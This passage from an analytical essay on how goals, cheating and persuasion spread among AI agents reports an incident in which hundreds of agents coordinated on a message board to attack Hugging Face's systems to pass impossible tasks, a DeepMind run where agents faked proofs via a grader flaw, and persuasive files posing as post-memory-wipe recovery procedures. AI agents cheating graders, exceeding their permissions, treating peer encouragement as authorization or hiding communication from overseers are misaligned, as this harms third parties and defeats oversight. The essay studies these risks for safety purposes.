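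The agents that made these sacrifices may have given up less than it appears. Many thought the scorer would fail them whatever they did, because their records already showed that they had seen the answer. One reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". By contrast, an agent that thought it would probably pass abandoned a similar experiment minutes before submitting, because it might have spoiled the agent's result.

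Agents were also influenced by what other agents did. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some agents may also have treated requests from peers as instructions. One coordinating agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some settings, which could explain why they were so willing to take orders.

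### What the agents checked

The agents were fairly good at checking technical claims. When one agent proposed the shortcut for producing proofs, another tested it on its own task and reported that it worked. When an agent blamed a series of unexplained restarts on a lack of memory, others replied with counterexamples and the theory lost support. They did less well with a forecast of the next wave of restarts. It persuaded some agents to hurry their plans, but the wave did not come.

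The belief about the scorer was much harder to test, because an agent stopped running once it had submitted its answer and could not tell the others whether it had passed. People are often protected by finding out later that a claim is false, but the agents had almost no chance to do this for the belief that mattered most.

They also began to check who was speaking. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Several agents then started signing their messages. A signer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching key, which anyone can use to confirm that a message came from the holder of the secret key. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

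A valid signature shows that two messages came from the same agent, but not that this agent had any right to give orders or that the order was acceptable. The agents wanted signatures mainly for important messages, such as permission to proceed with a plan. If the plan was harmful, better identity checks would only have helped them carry it out more reliably.

Agents often recognised that hacking Hugging Face went beyond their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but these checks on the goal rarely stopped them. The agents that followed a malicious adviser in Robinson's tests also seldom acted on their own judgement. Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another kept attacking but would not use a credential that could have shut down or deleted Hugging Face's machines.

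The group did obey one ethical veto. An agent wanted to email the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access, and asked the board for "CONSENT or VETO" before doing so. A second agent objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system, and the first agent dropped the idea. The agent that objected was probably taking part in the attack itself, and both agents accepted the attack's goal even though they were willing to question this tactic.

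Asking the board was also a poor safeguard, because the agents giving permission were mostly doing the same things. In another case, an agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none arrived. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried. Some thought reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it.

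### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns behind the incident: cheating to earn a higher score, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and "agents adopting goals from one another". According to the report, agents did not consistently distrust goals from their peers. In its main example, an agent was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped, reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent welcomed this as "authorization" and continued.

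The agent had stopped before the message and resumed after it, which is unusually good evidence that the message changed what it did. But the peer did not give the agent its goal, because the agent had already been preparing to run the code. The message overcame the agent's reservations about running it, because the agent mistook a peer's encouragement for permission from someone entitled to give it. OpenAI now plans to train its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

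OpenAI thinks the communication grew out of training in which models learned to delegate work to one another through an official tool. In rare cases, agents without the tool improvised other channels, and the training reinforced the habit.

OpenAI's technical report describes the incident as a rare combination of impossible tasks, long persistence and messages from peers. The evidence for the role of impossible tasks is strong. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to use the board.

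The word "rare" suits the company responsible but describes only part of what happened. OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other notes since May. In *Import AI 472*, a newsletter about AI research, Clark describes 18,000 posts made in June on an obscure German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents shared answers to a web-search task and ways around their restrictions. So agents had found ways to communicate more than once, even if an attack by hundreds of them on another company was new.

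### How much the incident can tell us

About 95% of the agents were copies of a single research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. If copies of a model tend to react alike, we learn much less from 700 of them joining an attack than we would from 700 people separately deciding to join one.

The agents on the board were also an unusual sample. Most had found it while looking for ways to cheat on tasks they were stuck on. The investigators received transcripts only of agents that had some contact with the board, so any agent that gave up on an impossible task or kept within its limits would be missing. The 90% therefore describes agents that were already breaking the rules, and we can't apply it to agents in general.

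OpenAI had also left out safeguards that it uses in its products. In a later test, the models' tendency to break into computer systems fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. The same behaviour is therefore less likely among ordinary users' agents, but the result doesn't show how those agents would respond to persuasive peers.

Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the records. They found that it often adopted the agents' viewpoint, and they worry that it made the agents look more coordinated and better intentioned than they were. The evidence of altruism is therefore less certain than the number of agents that took part.

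### A hundred agents and 71 mathematics problems

Cheating spread faster but much less completely when Google DeepMind set 100 copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro to work on 71 mathematics problems, according to Clark's summary of the company's paper. The agents could post on a public board, message each other privately and read every accepted proof in a shared library. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that a dishonest proof would earn nothing.

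In the first 57 minutes, the agents correctly solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader that let a false proof pass as a real one. The trick spread through the library and later through messages, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34 problems.

| Response | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Used the trick without hesitation | 9 |
| Hesitated, then used it | 5 |
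| Refused and objected | 24 |
| Never learned of it | 62 |

The 27 minutes are how long the problems lasted, not how long it took to convert the group. Each problem closed for everyone once one agent had a proof accepted, so the 14 agents that cheated needed to fake only two or three proofs each. Of the 38 agents that knew about the trick, 24 objected to it, but the group still produced 34 false results.

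Agents that gave in after hesitating had seen false proofs enter the library without penalty, and some concluded that the warning was a bluff. Vaid's agents drew a similar conclusion after a cheat was accepted. Others had worked honestly on a problem and then seen it claimed first with a cheat. These inferences about what the grader would reward were reasonable, but they had no bearing on whether the proofs were genuine.

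The objectors tried hard to stop the cheating. One filed bug reports, demanded disqualifications and announced that it would prove nothing more until someone restored integrity. Another told the public board that the whole event was "a sham". But nobody was monitoring the reports, and the agents had no means of removing a false proof or penalising its author. One objector suspected that the exercise was a test of its honesty, which may have made it behave better.

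### Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, had tens of thousands of members at its peak, which may have given goals many chances to spread. Its agents have produced a lobster-themed religion, a manifesto and complaints about their human operators, according to research that *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reviews. But a post about a religion may be only a passing performance. Papadopoulos and colleagues, who also ran a private copy of the site, examined real Moltbook posts up to 18 March 2026. They found messages that appeared designed to spread themselves, but these came from one or a few agents and did not seem to pass from one agent to another.

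Agents on Moltbook may ignore most of what they see. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) cites a finding that nearly all active agents became linked within a day but replied to one another far less than people do on Reddit or Bluesky. They mainly broadcast. If agents do ignore most posts, the lack of spread, like the failure of most advertising, tells us little about how well they would judge a message they had considered carefully.

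Another explanation, from research cited in *Behavioral Determinants*, is that an agent's conduct on Moltbook depends mostly on the instructions in its SOUL.md file and very little on how other agents respond to it. If so, agents would be hard to influence through posts but easy to influence through changes to the file. In some reported cases, an agent's personality drifted or became hostile after the agent edited its own file.

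Public posts would also not reveal an agent that adopted a goal on the site and acted on it elsewhere without posting about it. The analysis is therefore better evidence that self-spreading messages had not become common by March than that no agent had ever adopted a goal there.

### Why the outcomes differed

The three groups differed in many ways, so any explanation is tentative. The most plausible one is that a goal spreads easily when it helps agents with something they are already trying to do.

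| | Hugging Face incident | DeepMind run | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| What joining offered | A possible way to pass an impossible task | Quick credit for hard problems | Usually nothing useful for the agent's own work |
| Contact | Hours or days of close cooperation | 27 minutes, with most agents unaware | Many posts, few replies |
| Take-up | Over 90% of 533 established users of the board | 14 of the 38 agents that knew | No clear spread between agents |

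This explains the contrast between the Hugging Face incident and Moltbook fairly well. An agent that can't finish its task has a strong reason to read a message offering a solution, while a Moltbook agent has little reason to care about a stranger's manifesto. The Hugging Face agents also answered each other's questions and divided up work, so each had many chances to hear about the attack from peers that had already helped it.

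It is harder to explain why so many of DeepMind's agents objected. The harm was smaller than in the Hugging Face attack, so we might have expected more of them to join in. Some of the difference must come from which agents the researchers counted, since DeepMind's figures include all 100 agents, while the Hugging Face figures leave out agents that never looked for a way to cheat. DeepMind's agents had also been making honest progress until the trick appeared, and most had only minutes to decide. The five that changed their minds did so after watching others win by cheating, and more might have followed if the problems had lasted longer.

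Being copies of one model can't be the whole explanation, because DeepMind's agents were also copies and still split into cheats and objectors. Small differences in what each agent had seen and done were apparently enough to divide them. But in a shared system, a minority that accepts a bad idea can affect everyone. The 24 objectors kept their own work honest but had no effect on what the library contained.

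## What could weaken or strengthen filtering among AI agents

On Sperber's account, people stay vigilant because speakers often want something different from their listeners, liars get bad reputations, and victims bear the loss and remember who caused it. People can also ask someone who sees things differently. These conditions are mostly weaker for AI agents, and how much weaker depends partly on how developers train the agents and what the agents can remember.

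### Conflicting interests and the cost of being fooled

AI agents have no evolutionary history of losing food or allies by believing liars. Models do learn about swindlers from the human writing they train on, and large models can discount a salesman's advice. But they are then trained to follow instructions and to give answers that people rate highly. Presumably almost all the instructions in that training come from someone the model is supposed to obey, so it gets little practice in refusing a request because of who sent it.

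The way agents receive messages may make this worse. In most of the chain experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, a peer's message appeared where a user's instructions normally go in the context, so an agent could easily mistake a peer's request for its user's. This explanation is plausible but untested. Testing it would require two models that differ only in whether they were trained to please users.

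There is more evidence about training agents to cooperate, which might weaken their filtering. OpenAI traced its agents' improvised message boards to training in which they delegated work to sub-agents. In one training run for the research model that led the Hugging Face attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. In such training, nearly every peer works for the same company and has no reason to lie. In the earlier payoff model, believing every message did better than filtering when more than about 95% of messages were true. An agent rewarded only for results might therefore learn to trust its peers, which would leave it badly prepared for a malicious one. OpenAI's figures don't test this directly, because they measure what agents shared, not whether they believed false messages.

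Agents also don't bear the losses when they are fooled. If a malicious adviser leads a shopping agent to a scam, the user loses the money, and the model stays the same unless its developer uses the failure in later training. Developers can penalise such failures, but only the ones they notice. For example, OpenAI describes an agent that had to publish a post with a particular time on a test website. The site had no way to set the time, so the agent took control of the machine and changed it, and the training process rewarded this.

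### Reputation and memory

An agent's operator can give it a new name in seconds, so a bad reputation is easy to escape. It is also unclear whom to blame for a lie. If one copy of a model lies because of something in its memory file, distrusting every copy would mean ignoring a lot of good information, but distrusting only that copy achieves little if the operator can replace it. Reputations would probably work better if they belonged to the person or company running the agent.

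Memory wipes weaken both vigilance and contagion among AI agents. An agent that has caught a peer lying forgets who lied after a wipe, unless it made a note. But a wipe also removes any influence that the agent didn't save. In Vaid's experiments, wipes removed most of the effect of seeing an accepted cheat.

Memory wipes also give persuaders a new opportunity. After a wipe, an agent has to learn from its files what it was doing, and it can't remember whether it wrote them. Some of the messages refined by Papadopoulos and colleagues relied on this. One addressed an agent "with no memory of writing it", and another was presented as a standard recovery procedure to follow after a wipe. An agent that obeys such a file may think it is resuming its own plans and so see no outside speaker to distrust. Someone with severe amnesia who relied on notes would have the same problem.

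Editable instruction files such as SOUL.md add to the danger, since carriers passed a message on far more often when they had saved it there than when they had it only in another file. Part of this gap may arise because agents usually chose where to save the message, and those that chose an ordinary file may have been less convinced. Making the instruction file read-only still seems an easy precaution, though it would not stop every message. Claude Haiku 4.5 was often reluctant to change its SOUL.md, and the whale and AI welfare messages spread among Haiku agents through extra files instead. Once a message is widespread, operators may have to reset most of the carriers at once, because any they miss can spread it to the others again.

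### Independent judgement and trust in copies

A person who doubts a claim can ask a friend with different experience, but an AI agent often works most closely with copies of itself. The agent has some reason to trust a copy, since it probably has similar aims, but the copy may have different instructions or a corrupted memory file. The copy is also likely to make the same mistakes, so its agreement adds little evidence.

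Some models seem to favour copies slightly. In the social games run by Chang and colleagues, three of the four models' stated wish to cooperate with copies of themselves rose by 5 to 10 percentage points after play, while Llama 3.3 70B's fell by 8 to 11. Those three models' wish to cooperate with different AI systems rose by less or not at all. The reminders that kept agents agreeable also raised the wish to cooperate with copies, by 10 to 14 points in all four models. If these answers reflect real trust, the reminders could counter one kind of bad influence but make agents more open to a corrupted copy. But these are only questionnaire answers, and wanting to cooperate with an agent is different from believing what it says.

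Copies of a model also make poor reviewers of each other. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had each model grade other models' answers by comparing them with its own. The graders overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

Groups can also change an agent's judgement in ways that testing it alone would miss. In Magistrali and Shani's work, a single agent dismissed two similar security alerts at rates only 4 percentage points apart. In groups of 12 whose members saw only one another's decisions, the gap was 28 points.

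Agents can filter persuasion better when they see one another's reasons as well as decisions. For one of these alerts, planted attackers raised dismissals by 21 points when the honest agents saw only decisions, but had almost no effect when the honest agents also saw one another's reasons. The difference was in the same direction in all eight pairs of runs. Agents who see reasons can check them instead of only counting votes. Attackers still sometimes won over groups that shared their reasons, and all these results come from one small model.

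### When many agents fail together

Suppose 100 agents each have a 5% chance of accepting a harmful message. If they decide independently, about five will accept it, and there is only a 0.6% chance that none will. If they are identical and always decide alike, the average is still five, but there is a 95% chance that none will accept it and a 5% chance that all 100 will.

Now suppose the sender has 50 different messages, each with a separate 5% chance of working. The chance that at least one works on the identical agents is

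1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

So the sender has about a 92% chance of converting all the identical agents. Independent agents wouldn't do much better if they had to read all 50 messages, because about 92 of the 100 would accept at least one. Identical agents do much worse than independent ones when the sender has a copy of the model and can test messages in private. The sender can then find a message that works and send only that one, which would convert all 100 identical agents but only about five independent ones.

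Papadopoulos and colleagues refined messages in a similar way. The action messages they developed on Claude Haiku 4.5 usually worked on Google's Gemini 3 Flash too, so using models from different companies would not have been enough to stop them.

Real agents fall somewhere between independent and identical. Copies of one model can act differently because they have read different things and because models choose their words partly at random. Among DeepMind's hundred copies, some cheated and others objected. Still, copies are more alike than people are. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports that models made much more similar choices than people did when there was nothing to gain from agreeing.

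Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared how 71 models answered multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that their majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 answered correctly, but the others outvoted it too often.

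A simple formula shows how much independent judgement is left. If n agents' errors have an average correlation of ρ, together they are worth about

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one. At the same correlation, 100 models would be worth only about 2.5. In the example of 100 agents, the average number of converts would still be five, but the standard deviation would be about 14, compared with 2 for independent agents and 22 for identical ones.

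These studies measured wrong answers, though, and some questions would mislead almost anyone, so evidence about attacks is more relevant. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared which jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safety training) worked on which models. For each of 25 sets of training data, models that shared their initial training run had the most similar weaknesses. Models trained separately on the same data were less alike, and models trained on different data were the least alike. This suggests that variety does help, and that even retraining on the same data adds some variety.

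That variety may shrink as models improve. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, two capable models from different companies were more alike than two weak models from the same company. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that smaller models trained on a large model's outputs may also inherit its weaknesses. The number of companies supplying a system's models is therefore a poor measure of its variety.

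Variety also increases the risk when a single failure is enough to cause harm. In the example, at least one of 100 independent agents accepts the harmful message 99.4% of the time, compared with 5% for identical agents. Agents on a coding team often share a machine, so an attacker who controls one may not need the others. Varied models protect best when the danger is that all the agents fail at once, as in a market or a panel of reviewers.

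Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, reach a similar conclusion using theoretical models with invented numbers. The models treat agents' reliance on the same AI model as a risk that adding more agents cannot reduce. Nagaraj and Lee also find that separating agents' computer systems may not contain an outbreak if the agents can still persuade one another.

### Influence that leaves nothing to judge

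A recipient can filter a message only if it contains something to judge. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect called subliminal learning, in which a model's preference passes to another model through data that seem to have nothing to do with it. A typical experiment has three steps:

1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a preference, such as a love of owls.
2. The teacher writes sequences of numbers, and the researchers remove any that refer to owls.
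3. They train a "student" model on the numbers and ask for its favourite animal. It now names owls more often.

The original explanation depends on the teacher and student models starting out identical. The internal changes that made the teacher prefer owls also slightly changed the numbers it wrote. When the student learns to imitate those numbers, it tends to make some of the same internal changes and so picks up some of the preference, without ever receiving a claim it could reject.

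Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared starting point isn't necessary but makes a large difference. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of students favoured the animal more than any comparison student did, by a median of 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and saw their training data in different orders, 19% did, by a median of 0.8 points. One of those students gained 61 points, so large effects between different models are rare but possible.

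The signal may be simple. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that appeared equally often, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in one family of small models, but only 5% to 36% remained in another.

Other researchers have found the effect unreliable. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports a meaningful transfer in only one of four models when the preference came from a prompt. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between models from the OLMo and Qwen families. It is also unclear whether a goal ever passes this way. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that a student that names owls more often may have picked up the teacher's liking for owls or only the idea of an owl.

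Subliminal learning requires training, so it can't spread through an ordinary conversation. Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (*Thought Virus*, 2026) looked for a similar effect between agents that only exchange messages. They first tried all 1,000 three-digit numbers in the system prompt of a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, to find those that made it favour a particular animal. For example, telling it to love 613 made it name lions more often. They then connected six agents in a line, told the first to love one of these numbers and spread that love, and asked every agent for its favourite animal. They discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal.

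The effect weakened along the line of agents. On average, the first agent named the lion 20 times as often after a conversation about a lion number as after one about a random number, while the sixth named it about twice as often. The sixth agent showed a clear effect for only three of the ten animals.

Weckbecker and colleagues found that numbers chosen to change a model's truthfulness had very little effect on the last agent in a line of three. That agent answered 73.8% of questions correctly when the numbers were chosen to make the model less truthful and 74.2% when they were chosen to make it more truthful. By contrast, openly instructing a single agent to behave badly cut its accuracy from 79% to 63%.

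These agents had something to judge, since a peer was urging them to love a number, and a wary agent could have refused. But they couldn't see the link between that number and lions. The link is specific to each model, so using a mixture of models should break it. Hidden transmission seems more dangerous when developers train one model on another's outputs, because the model being trained has no chance to refuse.

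### Settled goals and trained refusal

Agents with settled goals should be more resistant to persuasion than idle ones, because a new goal would compete with the one they already have. An agent trying to finish a program, for example, would have less time for it if it also took up the cause of whales. Busy agents did spread messages less, but mostly through forgetfulness, so Gemini 3.1 Pro is a better example. It resisted with an ordinary SOUL.md file but began to give way when the file said only that the model's identity was undefined.

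Settled goals protect an agent much less against a harmful plan that appears to serve them. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face joined because they thought the attack would help with their own tasks. An agent that defends its goals will also defend bad ones, perhaps even against its developers.

Training agents to refuse particular kinds of message may be safer than training them to protect their goals in general. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to any instruction to copy a message, so they didn't need to work out whether the rest of it was harmful. Papadopoulos and colleagues couldn't refine a message to get past Sonnet even when the action it asked for was harmless. A brief warning in the prompt had a similar effect on weaker models. So agents can resist strongly without ever having been deceived, if developers know what to train or warn them against. But like the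 warning, such training would miss a cheat that agents copy from another agent's code, and it might block useful requests to pass something on.

### Whether selection would favour resistance

If agents could copy themselves, or if operators copied the most successful ones, resistance to persuasion might evolve, because agents that wasted their time on whales would leave fewer copies. But receptive agents also learn more from their peers, so the outcome depends on how common harmful goals are.

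Suppose that operators make one copy of each resistant agent. Receptive agents work better in teams, so operators make 1.1 copies of each on average, but only 0.7 if the agent has caught a harmful goal. If a share q of receptive agents have caught one, they average

1.1(1 − q) + 0.7q = 1.1 − 0.4q

copies each. This is more than one as long as q is below 25%. Receptive agents therefore gain ground while harmful goals are rare and lose it when they are common. As resistance spreads, the goals become rarer and resistance pays less, so the population may end up with both kinds of agent. In a similar way, people have less reason to get vaccinated when a disease is rare.

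The result changes if the goal makes its carriers copy themselves more. If carriers left 1.3 copies each, receptive agents would always do better than resistant ones. Copying an agent with its files would also copy the goal, so the goal could spread without persuading anyone.

This is all argument, and the numbers are invented. Papadopoulos and colleagues selected messages for their ability to spread but kept the agents the same. Messages may also have an advantage over agents, because a message can change each time agents meet, while a model changes only when its developer retrains it.

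The closest thing to a measurement of selection on agents comes from OpenAI's training, which reinforced improvised communication because it helped agents complete tasks. The selection was done by a developer rather than occurring among agents that copy themselves, but it still favoured agents that used what their peers told them. Developers quickly notice an agent that cooperates badly, because its work doesn't get done. They are less likely to notice an agent that has quietly adopted a peer's goal, so unless they test for this, their choices will probably favour agents that are receptive to their peers.
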